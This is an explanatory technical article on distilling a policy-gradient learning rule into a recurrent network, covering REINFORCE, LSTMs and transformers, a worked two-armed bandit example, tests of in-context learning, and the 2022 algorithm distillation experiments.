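# Distilling a Policy-Gradient Learning Rule into a Recurrent Network

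## Policy gradients, recurrent networks and learning without weight changes

In reinforcement learning, a program improves at a task by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Most such systems use a neural network, and after each stretch of experience a learning algorithm slightly changes the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Distilling the algorithm means copying this learning process into a second network. Researchers run the algorithm on many tasks, record the observations, actions and rewards, and train the second network to predict each action from the record up to that point. If this works, the second network gets better at a new task without any change to its own weights.

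A learning history is the full sequence of observations, actions and rewards that an algorithm produces while it learns one task. The algorithm is the teacher (papers often call it the source algorithm), and the network that learns to predict these histories is the student. It is an open question whether the student acquires a rule that still works in unfamiliar conditions or only a habit that fits the tasks in those histories. The choice between learning by changing weights and learning without changing them also matters for current language models. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) compares agents that adapt after deployment through their context, through weight updates, or through both.

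### The policy-gradient update

An agent acts in an environment in discrete time steps. At each step it receives an observation, takes an action and gets a reward, which is a single number. Its policy π assigns a probability to each possible action given the observation, and θ stands for the weights of the network that computes π. The return is the reward from the present step onward, with later rewards usually counting for less:

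R_t = r_t + γr_{t+1} + γ²r_{t+2} + …

Here γ, the discount factor, is at most 1. The agent's goal is the highest expected return.

Policy-gradient methods change θ in the direction that raises expected return. The agent has no formula for expected return, only the rewards it happened to get, and Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, showed that these are enough. In the REINFORCE update, an agent that took action a and received return R sets

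θ ← θ + α(R − b)∇log π(a).

The last factor, ∇log π(a), is the direction in weight space that most quickly makes the action just taken more likely. Taking the logarithm divides the gradient of π by π, so an unlikely action gets a larger update, which makes up for how seldom the agent tries it. The factor (R − b) is the return minus a baseline b, roughly the return the agent would ordinarily expect. The update makes the action more likely if the return is above the baseline and less likely if it is below. The learning rate α sets the size of the step.

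Suppose a policy has two actions and one weight w, and the probability of action 1 is 1/(1 + e^(−w)). When the agent takes action 1, ∇log π is 1 minus that probability. If w starts at 0, both actions have probability 0.5. If the agent then takes action 1 and earns a reward of 1 against a baseline of 0.5, with α = 0.1, the weight rises by 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025 and the probability of action 1 rises from 0.5 to about 0.506. Learning histories from such a rule therefore tend to be long, with little visible change from one episode (one run of the task from start to finish) to the next, which is a practical problem for any network that has to learn from them.

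Williams proved that the average update points along the gradient of expected reward when all weights share one learning rate. The baseline b is meant to reduce the noise in single updates. It does not change the average update as long as b does not depend on the action taken, because the average of b∇log π(a) over actions is b times the gradient of the total probability, which is zero since the total is always 1. Williams's example of a baseline is a running average of past rewards.

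Actor-critic methods replace b with a learned estimate V(s) of the return to expect from state s. The policy is the actor and the value estimate is the critic. The best-known example here is A3C, which *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016) introduced. Many copies of the agent act in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment, and all of them update shared weights. In place of (R − b), A3C uses an estimate of the advantage, meaning how much better an action turned out than the state had promised:

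A_t = r_t + γr_{t+1} + … + γ^(k−1)r_{t+k−1} + γ^k V(s_{t+k}) − V(s_t).

A3C uses the value estimate as the baseline. It also uses the estimate in place of all the rewards after the next k steps, so the agent can update without waiting for the episode to finish. A3C adds a bonus for keeping the policy random, which discourages the policy from settling too early on a poor choice.

A plain REINFORCE learner has to keep only its policy parameters θ and baseline b between updates. An actor-critic learner keeps the critic's weights instead of b, and usually some running averages for the optimiser. The rest of the learner is a fixed procedure in both cases.

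### What recurrent networks carry forward

A recurrent network processes a sequence one element at a time and carries a set of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. Irie and Gershman (2025), in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, write the simplest version as

s_t = σ(W^R s_{t−1} + W^I x_t),

where x_t is the current input, s_t the new hidden state, W^R and W^I two weight matrices and σ a squashing function. The same matrices apply at every step. After training they no longer change, and the hidden state is the only thing that does. A trained recurrent network is thus a fixed map from (state, input) to (new state, output). When the network acts as an agent, the output is a probability for each action.

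The usual training method is backpropagation through time. It treats the network as a long network without loops, made of one copy for each time step, with the same weights in every copy. It runs this long network forward over the sequence, compares the outputs with the targets, passes the errors backward from copy to copy, and adds up each weight's gradient over all the copies.

The backward pass is the weak point because, as Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997) explain in *Long Short-Term Memory*, each step back multiplies the error by a weight and by the slope of the squashing function. The error grows exponentially if this product stays above 1 and shrinks towards zero if it stays below 1. At a factor of 0.9 per step, about 0.003 per cent of the error is left after 100 steps. A student would therefore get almost no training signal for connecting its current action with a reward from several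 episodes ago.

Their remedy, the LSTM, adds memory cells whose content passes to the next step with a weight of exactly 1, so error travelling back along this path neither shrinks nor grows. Gates, which are small trained units, control when new information enters a cell and when its content affects the rest of the network. Later versions add a gate that can scale down the old content. On artificial tasks, the original LSTM learned to use information from more than 1,000 steps earlier.

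A transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, stores a growing list of vectors, whereas an LSTM stores a summary of fixed size. For each element of the sequence, the transformer computes and stores two vectors, a key and a value. To produce an output, it scores all the stored keys against a query from the current step and takes a weighted average of the values. The computation this requires grows with the square of the sequence length, so practical transformers have a maximum length, the context window, and drop anything older. A transformer can retrieve any detail within this window, while an LSTM has to compress its experience as it arrives and can't recover a detail it fails to store. A transformer is not strictly a recurrent network, but for present purposes its stored keys and values serve as a hidden state.

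### How a change of state can replace a change of weights

Ordinary learning also has a fixed part. The REINFORCE formula is the same on every trial, and only the numbers it acts on change. It takes the old θ and b, along with the latest observation, action and reward, and returns a new θ and b. A recurrent network has the same form, since it maps a state and an input to a new state. If the network's hidden activations hold θ and b, and its frozen weights compute the REINFORCE formula in place of program code, it learns exactly as the original learner does.

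Cotter and Conwell (1990), in *Fixed-weight networks can learn*, proved that recurrent networks with fixed weights can approximate most of the weight-changing learning algorithms then in use. Younger, Hochreiter and Conwell (2001), in *Meta-Learning with Backpropagation*, sketched the construction for a single connection of weight w, with a rule that computes the new w from the input, the output, the error and the old w. They replace the rule with a recurrent network that approximates it and keeps the old w circulating as a signal in a loop. They then replace the connection with a unit that multiplies the input by this signal, so no weight needs to change.

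The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. Younger and colleagues tested this by training recurrent networks on long sequences of examples drawn from many different functions, giving the network the correct answer to each example one step late. Of the architectures they tested, only the LSTM fully succeeded. With its weights frozen, it needed about ten examples to learn a new two-input Boolean function and about 35 for a quadratic function of two variables. The Boolean network had given each of the sixteen possible functions its own binary code across four memory cells, so its "learning" amounted to identifying which of sixteen known functions the examples came from. The network for quadratics held continuous values, which is at least closer to fitting a function.

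Size also limits what the hidden state can hold, because storing the teacher's weights directly would require a hidden state as large as the teacher. In *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (Laskin, Wang and colleagues, 2022), the A3C teacher had hidden layers of 128 units, which means 16,384 weights between one such layer and the next, while the LSTM student had a hidden size of 512. Such a student can hardly be running the teacher's update on the teacher's weights, so it has to carry something more compact, such as an estimate of where the goal is.

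The line between state and weights is also partly a matter of description. Irie and Gershman review networks whose hidden state is a matrix, which can equally well be described as a set of weights that change during use. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) derives a similar equivalence for a transformer block. Processing an input with context gives the same result as processing it without context after a small, low-rank change to some of the block's weights. This equivalence is a good reason not to treat in-context learning (improvement that comes from the contents of a model's input or state, with no change to its weights) as inferior by definition. But it is not evidence that the implied weight change resembles a policy-gradient step, because it also holds when the context is useless.

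### Imitation by next-action prediction, inside two loops

To produce a student in practice, researchers mostly use plain imitation. Laskin and colleagues define an algorithm as a policy that depends on a long history, where "long" means long enough to span the teacher's updates. Training then adjusts the student's weights φ to minimise

L(φ) = −Σ log P_φ(a_t | h_{t−1}, o_t),

summed over every step of every learning history. Here o_t is the current observation, h_{t−1} is everything before it, and a_t is the action the teacher took. The loss is low when the student gave that action a high probability.

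This training should yield a student that learns because the teacher improves over the course of each history, from acting almost at random to acting well. To predict the teacher's actions throughout, the student has to infer from the history how far the teacher has progressed and what it will do after its next update. Expert distillation, which applies the same training to trajectories of an already trained agent, is the natural control because those trajectories contain no learning to copy.

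The argument is limited because the loss contains no term for return, so predicting one of the teacher's mistakes lowers the loss as much as predicting a good move. The student also trains only on the teacher's histories, but in use it conditions on its own actions, so its early errors become part of the history it works from.

Still, imitating a learning procedure can work well in simple settings. In a side experiment in *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) trained a recurrent network to copy the choices of the Gittins index, a near-optimal method for bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among several "arms" with unknown payouts. The network performed as well as the Gittins index on test problems. But the index is calculated from counts of wins and losses, without gradient steps, so it is probably easier to copy than REINFORCE.

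This kind of training, called meta-learning, puts one learning process inside another. The outer loop changes the student's weights slowly, over many tasks. In the inner loop, the hidden state changes while the student works on one task. For the inner loop to amount to learning, the hidden state has to carry over from one episode to the next, so that a goal found in the first episode can guide the second. Experimenters therefore reset it only when the task changes. The outer loop can train the student by imitation, as in distillation, or by reward, as in the main RL² experiments. Imitation also involves a third learning process, the teacher's own, which ends before the outer loop begins.

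### Four tests of a copied learner

*A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "in-context improvement" for a return that rises while the weights stay frozen. Different mechanisms can produce this improvement. One hypothesis the survey discusses for early recurrent learners is that the network identifies the training task most similar to the current one and then acts as if it were in that task, much as the Boolean network did. REINFORCE sets a stricter standard because its formula contains no final step and no list of tasks. Four questions distinguish these cases.

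1. Does the student keep improving past the training horizon, the longest stretch of learning in its training data?
2. Does it improve on a new task of the same family, meaning one that shares observations, actions and structure with the training tasks and differs in a few settings, such as where the goal is?
3. Does it improve on a task of another family?
4. Does it reach a higher return than any in its training histories?

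Test 1 is informative only if the task still leaves room for improvement at the horizon, since a student that has already reached the best possible return will show a flat curve whatever it has learned. Test 4 also requires room for improvement, because no student can pass if the teacher's histories reach the optimum. A student can pass Test 4 and fail Test 1 if it beats its teacher's best return early on and then stops improving.

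Published claims are easiest to misread at the boundary between tests 2 and 3, because papers often use "out-of-distribution" for both kinds of task. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discusses a bandit experiment in which the arms that usually give a reward in testing are the ones that seldom did in training. The student still improves, which memory of the good arms cannot explain. But the number of arms, the actions and the form of the reward are unchanged, so the experiment is a hard version of test 2 and does not show how the student would do on test 3.

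Learning faster than the teacher does not by itself pass any of the four tests, because the speed can come from how the training data was prepared. If each history keeps only every tenth episode, a student that copies it faithfully will make in one episode the progress that took the teacher ten. That student could still stop improving at the horizon, fail on any other family of tasks, and never exceed the best return in its data. In the experiments of Laskin and colleagues, the student needed much less experience than its teacher, but the teacher's final performance was slightly better.

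## A worked case: copying a policy-gradient bandit learner into a recurrent network

On a bandit task, a policy-gradient learner is small enough to follow by hand and to rebuild as a recurrent network. On each step the learner picks one of K arms and gets a reward r. It receives no observation, and its choice has no later consequences, so the return is simply that step's reward. The learner keeps one number per arm, the preference θ_i, and converts preferences into probabilities with the softmax function:

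π_i = exp(θ_i) / (exp(θ_1) + … + exp(θ_K)).

Equal preferences give equal probabilities, and raising one preference makes that arm more likely at the expense of all the others.

### The update and its state

REINFORCE needs the gradient of log π_a, the log probability of the arm the learner chose. For the softmax, log π_a equals θ_a minus the logarithm of the sum in the denominator. Differentiating with respect to θ_i, the first term gives 1 if i is the chosen arm and 0 otherwise, and the second gives exp(θ_i) divided by the sum, which is π_i. The gradient is therefore e_a − π, where e_a is a vector with a 1 in the position of the chosen arm and zeros elsewhere. The update becomes

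θ ← θ + α(r − b)(e_a − π).

This example has two arms, a learning rate α of 0.5, a fixed baseline b of 0.5 and starting preferences (0, 0), so both probabilities start at 0.5. The learner first picks arm 1, which gives a reward r of 1. The factor α(r − b) is 0.25 and e_a − π is (0.5, −0.5), so the preferences move to (0.125, −0.125) and π₁ rises to 0.562. Next the learner picks arm 2, which gives a reward of 0. The factor α(r − b) is −0.25 and e_a − π is (−0.562, 0.562), so the preferences move to about (0.266, −0.266) and π₁ rises again, to 0.630.

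If the same two events happen in the opposite order, π₁ ends at 0.615. The order matters because the size of each step depends on the policy at that moment. A student that only counted wins and losses would produce the same policy for both orders, so it could come close to this teacher but not match it.

The entries of e_a − π always add up to zero, so the preferences keep the same total throughout. With two arms, the difference d = θ₁ − θ₂ therefore holds everything the learner knows, and π₁ = 1/(1 + exp(−d)). For α = b = 0.5 and rewards of 0 or 1, the whole learning rule fits in four rows:

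| Event | Change in d | Change when π₁ = 0.5 | Change when π₁ = 0.88 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm 1 pays 1 | +0.5π₂ | +0.25 | +0.06 |
| Arm 1 pays 0 | −0.5π₂ | −0.25 | −0.06 |
| Arm 2 pays 1 | −0.5π₁ | −0.25 | −0.44 |
| Arm 2 pays 0 | +0.5π₁ | +0.25 | +0.44 |

Once the learner favours arm 1, results from arm 1 hardly change its policy, while a single result from arm 2 changes it a lot. This asymmetry distinguishes the policy gradient from simpler rules that also come to prefer the better arm.

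The learner is thus already a recurrent system, with state d and two inputs per step, the arm and the reward. Éltető, Stachenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, write all their candidate learners this way, as a starting state and a function

s_{t+1}, π_{t+1} = F(s_t, a_t, r_t).

### A network that runs the update

A hand-built copy starts with a single state unit that feeds back to itself with a weight of 1 and no squashing function. This unit stores d and adds any incoming input to it. The rest of the network has to compute the change in d from the current d, the arm and the reward.

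With rewards of 0 or 1 there are four possible events, and for each one the change in d is a smooth function of d. A few rectified linear units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, can approximate this function with connected straight segments. Each event has its own group of units, and every unit in the group receives a large negative input whenever the arm or the reward does not match that event. Only the group for the event that occurred then produces output, and the sum of all the outputs is the change in d. More units per group give a closer fit over any chosen range of d.

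The negative inputs substitute for multiplication. The update contains the product of (r − b) and a probability, which a network cannot compute just by adding signals together. If the reward takes only a few values, switching between curves is enough. Rewards on a continuous scale require actual multiplication, which a network can approximate from squares, since xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4. An LSTM can do this more easily because its gates already multiply one signal by another.

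A learned baseline adds a second state variable V, a running average of reward. V is simple to update, but the step in d now depends on the product of (r − V) and a probability, both of which vary continuously. With K arms, the state grows to K − 1 preference differences plus V.

Cotter and Conwell's theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, and for this learner they are few and easy to describe. However, the construction only derives these weights, and gradient descent on recorded choices might find a quite different solution that predicts about as well.

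### Distilling the learner from its records

The distillation itself takes four steps.

1. Draw many tasks, for example by picking each arm's chance of paying out at random between 0 and 1.
2. Start the teacher at θ = 0 on each task, run it for T steps, and record the arms and rewards.
3. Train the student on these histories. At each step it receives the previous arm and reward and outputs a probability for every arm. Backpropagation through time adjusts its weights to lower the log loss on the arm the teacher actually chose. Its hidden state resets at the start of each history.
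4. Freeze the weights and give the student a new task. It now samples an arm from its own output, and that arm and the resulting reward become its next input.

The recorded arms are a noisy training signal because the teacher samples them from π. No student can push the expected log loss below the entropy of the teacher's policy, which is 0.693 per step when both arms are equally likely. After the first step of the worked example, the teacher's π₁ is 0.562. A student that ignored the reward and stayed at 0.5 would have a log loss only about 0.008 per step higher than one that matched the teacher. On average, it takes around 390 recorded choices from that exact situation to favour 0.562 over 0.5 by odds of 20 to 1. The student pools evidence across situations, so it does not need 390 examples of each one, but the effect of a single update is still hard to detect from the choices.

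An experimenter who can run the teacher's code has two better options. The first is to record π at every step and train the student to match it. This removes the sampling noise without changing the average gradient, so one example of the situation above is enough to show that π₁ should be 0.562. The second is to record θ and train a network on single steps, with the old θ, the arm and the reward as input and the new θ as target. Each step is then a separate example with a known answer, so backpropagation through time is unnecessary. But the student must then store the teacher's parameters in a prescribed form, which is impractical for a large teacher.

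For the plain bandit learner, recording θ adds nothing, since d is log(π₁/π₂). Recording the baseline V, if the teacher learns one, does add information, because π doesn't determine V. Two teachers with the same π but with V at 0.2 and 0.8 choose arms with the same probabilities now, yet a reward of 1 changes θ four times as much in the teacher with the lower V. A student that sees only arms and rewards has to infer V from how strongly the teacher's later choices respond to rewards.

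Copying a finished agent is easier in this respect, because its policy gives the same probabilities whenever the same input returns, while a learning teacher's probabilities depend on everything that has happened so far in the task. In *Policy Distillation*, Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2015) trained much smaller networks to play Atari games at the level of the finished agents they copied, and merged several single-game policies into one network.

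### Experiments with a policy-gradient teacher

Miller, Eckstein and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Model Discovery via Disentangled RNNs*, carried out something very close to this distillation for a different purpose. They wanted to infer from an animal's choices how it learns, and they checked their method on artificial learners whose rules they knew. One of these, the Leaky Actor-Critic, uses the bandit update with a learned baseline, and its preferences shrink by a fixed fraction α_f on every step:

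V ← (1 − α_v)V + α_v r

θ ← (1 − α_f)θ + α_l(r − V)(e_a − π).

The teacher learned a two-armed bandit task with rewards of 0 or 1, where each arm's reward probability drifted during the session. The student was a recurrent network with five state variables. It took the previous choice and reward as input and was trained with log loss to predict the teacher's next choice, so its training data contained the teacher's sampled actions but not the teacher's probabilities.

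Unlike an ordinary recurrent network, the student had a separate small network to update each state variable. Every state variable and every input to these small networks passed through a noisy channel, and training penalized the information that each channel carried. A channel that did not improve prediction enough to outweigh its penalty ended up transmitting only noise, which in effect removed it.

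After training on the Leaky Actor-Critic, the student still used two of its five variables. One responded to reward regardless of the arm, as V does, and the other responded to both arm and reward, as the difference in preferences does. The curves relating each variable's old value to its new one had the same structure as the teacher's. The comparison used a session recorded from a rat, so the student's variables tracked the teacher's on a history that neither had produced.

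Miller and colleagues also trained the network on a Q-learning teacher, which keeps a running average of reward for each arm and favours the arm with the higher average. After training on 1,000 sessions of 500 trials, the network again kept two variables, but each now changed only when its own arm was chosen. The same architecture and loss produced two different rules, so the architecture alone is unlikely to have imposed the policy-gradient solution.

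This is good evidence that recorded choices contain enough information to recover a policy-gradient rule, but weaker evidence about what ordinary student networks learn. Miller and colleagues point out that standard recurrent networks tend to spread what they store over many entangled variables. An LSTM without the information penalty might also predict the same choices using a different rule.

Éltető and colleagues studied the same two teachers again with stricter scoring and asked which tasks reveal a learning rule fastest. Their system, ATLAS, uses reward schedules that fix in advance the reward each arm gives on each trial. It trains several networks of the same noisy-channel type on the data so far, then searches for the schedule on which the networks' predictions differ most. The search starts from a random schedule, flips single rewards and keeps each flip that increases the disagreement.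 ATLAS then runs the teacher on the chosen schedule, adds the result to the data and trains a new set of networks.

One of their measures represents a learner as a diagram of which variables influence which others, and counts a success only if the student's diagram matches the teacher's exactly. After 100 designed experiments, the diagrams matched in all eight runs for both teachers, Q-learning and the actor-critic. With rewards drawn by coin flip, this took 1,000 experiments. With slowly drifting rewards, which psychologists often use, it also took 1,000 experiments for Q-learning, and the diagrams never matched in every run for the actor-critic.

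The policy-gradient teacher was therefore harder to identify, at least from conventional tasks. The four-row table suggests that this is because the rule is easiest to recognise when the learner strongly favours one arm and then tries the other, which seldom happens on a slowly changing task. A designed schedule can make it happen. A distillation dataset may therefore benefit less from more histories of similar tasks than from new tasks on which competing rules would behave differently.

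Another measure compares internal states. Éltető and colleagues ran the teacher on held-out experiments and trained small networks to translate its states into the student's states and back. If both translations are accurate throughout a run, the two systems carry out equivalent computations. This approach builds on *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020), which studied recurrent networks trained on prediction and bandit tasks of 20 steps. For both teachers, the translation error after 100 experiments was significantly lower with designed schedules than with random ones. The students also predicted the teacher's choices well on hand-built test schedules unlike those in training, which is a fairly demanding version of test 2 (a new task from the same family).

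Both projects aim to discover models of behaviour, so they evaluate prediction and structure rather than the reward a student earns when it acts on its own. They also provide little evidence on test 1, improvement past the training horizon, because on a task whose payouts keep drifting, a learner reaches a steady level of performance early in the session and then only keeps up with the changes.

### Errors once the student acts for itself

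After step 4, the student's own choices affect the history it acts on. If it picks arm 2 where the teacher would probably have picked arm 1, it gets a different reward, its state changes differently, and its next choice depends on a history that the teacher might rarely have produced.

Lin, Bai and Mei (2023), in *Transformers as Decision Makers*, prove a limit on how much reward this can cost. For a student trained on n histories of T steps each, with probability at least 1 − δ,

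|student's reward − teacher's reward| ≤ cT²(√(log(N·T/δ)/n) + √ε).

Both rewards are expected totals over T steps, averaged over tasks, and c is a constant. N measures how many different learning rules the student's architecture can express. ε measures how far the best of these rules is from the teacher's rule.

One factor of T arises because small disagreements about the next action add up over T steps, and the other because a single divergent choice can affect all later rewards. With rewards between −1 and 1, the two totals can differ by at most 2T, so the bound is informative only if the bracket is smaller than 2/(cT). Ignoring the logarithm, keeping the loss per step constant when T doubles requires four times as many histories. More data does not reduce the ε term, which reflects the architecture.

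The guarantee holds only if the histories are independent, the new tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks, and the student runs for no more than the T steps it trained on. Training must also find the best-fitting student that the architecture allows, which nobody can promise for a neural network. The theorem does not require a transformer, so it also applies to a recurrent network, and the hand-built network above shows that ε can be small for the bandit learner. Under these conditions, the theorem guarantees test 2 on average over tasks, but it does not cover longer runs (test 1) or other task families (test 3). For test 4, a higher return than the teacher's, Lin and colleagues note that a student of a poor teacher will probably be poor too, however many histories it trains on.

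The T² is a worst case, and the bandit learner is more forgiving than that. Let p₁ and p₂ be the chances that each arm pays. Averaging over the learner's choices and the rewards, d changes per step by

2απ₁π₂(p₁ − p₂).

The baseline has dropped out, as it should. Suppose arm 1 always gives a reward and arm 2 never does, with α = 0.5 as before, so that the average change is π₁π₂. If a student misses its first reward, it stays at d = 0 while the teacher moves to 0.25. Since 0.25 is also the average change per step at d = 0, the student then runs about one step behind, and the difference in π₁ fades as both approach 1.

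The rule corrects errors that push the student towards the worse arm, but this takes longer because π₁π₂ is small there as well. A student at d = −3 needs about 26 steps to return to even odds. An error in the rule itself is more serious, since the student repeats it on every step.

### Beyond the training horizon

On the task where arm 1 always pays, d grows without bound, roughly as the logarithm of the number of steps. If each update equals its average, the teacher and any exact copy of it would pick the worse arm about 2 per cent of the time at step 50 and about 0.1 per cent at step 1,000.

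A plain recurrent network squashes its state into a fixed range, such as −1 to 1, so it can't hold a number that keeps growing. It could store π₁ − π₂, which always stays within that range, instead of d. But π₁ − π₂ is already 0.954 at step 50 and reaches only 0.998 at step 1,000, so 950 steps of learning have to fit into a gap of 0.044. By step 1,000 the average change per step is about two millionths. A network that has learned its update from noisy choices will not be that accurate, and its state will stall or drift.

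An LSTM's memory cell can keep growing, though its output passes through a squashing function before it affects the rest of the network. The forget gate, which scales down old content, causes a subtler problem. Suppose a student has learned the update perfectly, except that it keeps only 99 per cent of d from one step to the next. At step 50 it picks the worse arm about 4 per cent of the time, against the teacher's 2, which adds very little to its log loss. But the gains in d shrink over time, and the 1 per cent lost at each step soon cancels them. The student's error rate settles at about 3.5 per cent, while the teacher's falls to 0.1 per cent and below. Training on 50-step histories does almost nothing to correct this flaw, which is enough to make the student fail test 1.

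The Leaky Actor-Critic of Miller and colleagues has such a leak by design. Its preferences can't grow without limit, so a student copying it doesn't have to keep an ever-growing sum.

A participant in an online discussion about imitation and continual learning posted a notebook with an informal experiment in which an LSTM learned to imitate the upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm on a multi-armed bandit. The training histories covered 50 steps, but the LSTM kept learning until step 100 with its weights frozen.

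UCB keeps a count of tries and an average reward for each arm, and it picks the arm with the highest sum of the average and a bonus that shrinks as the arm gets more tries. It is not a policy-gradient method, because it has no preferences to adjust and takes no gradient steps. Its counts and totals don't depend on the order of events, so they are easier to keep than d. Twice the training horizon is also a short extension, and a student that had settled on a good arm by step 50 would look competent at step 100 even if it had stopped learning. The result is therefore weak evidence for recurrent students on test 1.

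### When the teacher is a multi-layer network

The bandit learner's state is one or two numbers. If the policy instead computes its probabilities from observations, the learner's state must include all the policy's weights. A small network with four inputs, two hidden layers of 64 units and two outputs has 4,610 weights, counting the constant that each unit adds to its input. The optimiser Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, which brings the learner's state to 13,830 numbers. A plain recurrent student with one state unit for each number would need about 191 million weights for the connections among those units, because the number of connections grows with the square of the number of units. Architectures whose state is a matrix need fewer weights for a state of the same size.

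Delayed rewards require the learner to store more. On a bandit, it can update as soon as an arm returns a reward. If the reward arrives several actions later, the learner also needs a record of what it did in the meantime, usually a running sum of ∇log π with one entry per weight.

The update also becomes harder to compute when the teacher has several layers. The bandit's arms influence one another only through π, but in a multi-layer teacher the change to each weight depends on the activations that reach it and on an error signal passed back through all the later layers. To copy the rule literally, the student would have to run the teacher's forward and backward pass at every update, using teacher's weights that exist only as activity in the student's hidden state.

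A larger teacher also changes which solution is easiest for the student to learn. On a two-armed bandit, a shortcut such as tallying wins and losses takes four numbers, which is more than the policy-gradient rule needs, so the shortcut saves no memory. When the teacher is the small network above, the student must store thousands of numbers to follow the rule, but if only the goal's position varies between tasks, a shortcut may need just the goal's two coordinates. If the rule and the shortcut predict the teacher's next action about equally well, the log loss does not favor the rule. A student as small as the LSTM that copied A3C also lacks the memory to follow it.

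## Algorithm distillation: the DeepMind experiments of 2022

Laskin and colleagues at DeepMind introduced algorithm distillation in 2022. To their knowledge, it was the first method to produce reinforcement learning without weight changes just by training a network to imitate recorded data. Their results with A3C as the teacher show how well a student can learn when it lacks the capacity to follow the policy-gradient update literally.

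Transformers had learned from reinforcement-learning data before. Gato, another DeepMind system, imitated expert agents on many tasks, and Decision Transformer imitated records of agents still in training. Neither improved at a new task through its own trial and error. Laskin and colleagues suspected that the training data was the cause. Gato's trajectories showed no learning, while Decision Transformer's data did. But in Decision Transformer's Atari experiments, the network received only the last 10 to 17 steps of games that can last thousands of steps, too few for an agent to improve much.

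### The method

In symbols, the definition of an algorithm that Laskin and colleagues use, a policy that depends on a long history, is

P: H ∪ O → Δ(A),

where H is the set of possible histories, O the set of observations and Δ(A) the set of probability distributions over actions. The definition leaves out everything inside the learner, such as A3C's weights and its critic, and keeps only the link between past experience and the next action. The student minimises the log loss on the teacher's actions, summed over all training tasks.

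Much as in the bandit example, the experimenters record the teachers, train the student and then run it with frozen weights. Each teacher trains on its own task until it converges. The student then trains on random stretches of c consecutive steps from the recorded histories, since whole histories would be too long for a transformer. In evaluation, the student's context starts empty and fills with its own experience. After c steps, the oldest entries start to drop out.

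The student was a small transformer with four layers and vectors of 64 numbers. During training, the experimenters hid 30 per cent of its inputs at random to keep it from overfitting.

### Tasks and teachers

Laskin and colleagues wanted environments that support many tasks and whose observations do not reveal the task. Episodes also had to be short enough for several to fit in the context, which ruled out Atari games.

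| Environment | What the agent has to find | Possible tasks | Reward | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | A good arm among 10, in 100 pulls | Varying payouts | Payout of the chosen arm | UCB |
| Dark Room | A goal square in a 9 × 9 room | 81 | 1 on every step at the goal | A3C |
| Dark Room (Hard) | A goal square in a 17 × 17 room | 289 | 1, once per episode | A3C |
| Dark Key-to-Door | A key and then a door in a 9 × 9 room | 6,561 | 1 for the key, 1 for the door | A3C |
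| Watermaze | A hidden platform in a 3D maze | Unlimited | 1 for reaching it | DQN |

In the dark rooms the agent observes only its own coordinates. It can move one square in any of four directions or stay still. Dark Room episodes last 20 steps and start in the centre, while Key-to-Door episodes last 50 steps and start at a random square. In Watermaze the agent receives camera images, and coloured patterns on the walls serve as landmarks.

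For the dark rooms, the team collected 2,000 learning histories from A3C running 100 actors in parallel, and for Watermaze, 4,000 histories from DQN with 16 actors. DQN estimates the return of each action and usually takes the action with the highest estimate, so it is not a policy-gradient method. UCB, the counting rule from the bandit notebook, is not one either. Only the dark-room experiments therefore directly test whether a network can copy a policy-gradient rule.

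A3C's policy network received the agent's position but not the goal's, so a teacher had to store whatever it learned about the goal's location in its weights. The student's weights are the same for every goal, so it has to get the location from its context.

### Why the context has to span episodes

Every Dark Room episode begins with the same observation, whatever the goal. If the context holds only the current episode, the student has no information about the goal until it happens to reach it, and loses that information when the next episode begins. The best it can do at the start is predict an average of what all the teachers did from the centre square. Earlier episodes in the context show where the reward was and how directly the agent went there, so the student can estimate both the goal and how far the learning has progressed.

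Laskin and colleagues tested this by training students with contexts of different lengths. Students began to improve with a context about one episode long, and near-optimal learning required a context of two to four episodes. A one-episode context helps because, early in a new episode, it still contains most of the previous one. According to the paper's text, the test used Dark Room, where two to four episodes are 40 to 80 steps, but according to the figure caption it used Key-to-Door, where they are 100 to 200 steps. Attention maps also show that the transformer uses several earlier episodes to choose an action.

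The student ran for up to 1,000 episodes with this short memory, so it cannot have kept a record of everything it tried. It more likely improved in small steps, each time producing behaviour slightly better than the behaviour in its context. The new episodes then replaced the old ones, so the next prediction started from a higher level.

A distilled student with a short context can use information only if it keeps reappearing. In *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation*, Ma, Zheng and Xiao (2026) demonstrated this problem on a bandit by inserting 50 random, unrewarded steps after the first 50 pulls. A student with a short context lost its early results and had to explore the arms again, but one whose context covered the whole history did not. Later designs, including theirs, add a separate long-term memory.

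### The bandit with swapped arms

During training, the reward was more likely to lie under the odd-numbered arms in 95 per cent of cases. Laskin and colleagues reversed this in testing, so that the even-numbered arms were usually better. They compared the student with an expert-distillation student and with RL², the recurrent network that learns from reward instead of imitation. The score was 0 for random choice and 1 for UCB.

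With the training distribution unchanged, both the algorithm-distillation student and RL² learned reliably. Expert distillation did poorly, though better than random choice. After the swap, only the algorithm-distillation student still learned well, and it came close to UCB.

The two training objectives explain much of this difference. Ma and colleagues derive the policy that minimises the distillation loss for a history x:

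π*(a | x) = Σ_M P(M | x) · P_teacher(a | x, M).

The ideal student averages what the teacher would do in each possible task M, weighted by the probability of M given the history x. UCB chooses arms using counts and averages computed from x, so its next choice is the same for every M. Since the weights P(M | x) add up to 1, this average reduces to UCB's own rule. Lin and colleagues reach the same conclusion for any teacher whose choices depend only on the recorded history. The ideal student would therefore behave the same way regardless of how often the odd arms were better in training.

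RL² maximises reward over its training tasks, where trying the odd-numbered arms first earns more reward. Its poor result after the swap is therefore expected. The swap is also a smaller change than it sounds, because the reward sometimes favoured even-numbered arms during training too.

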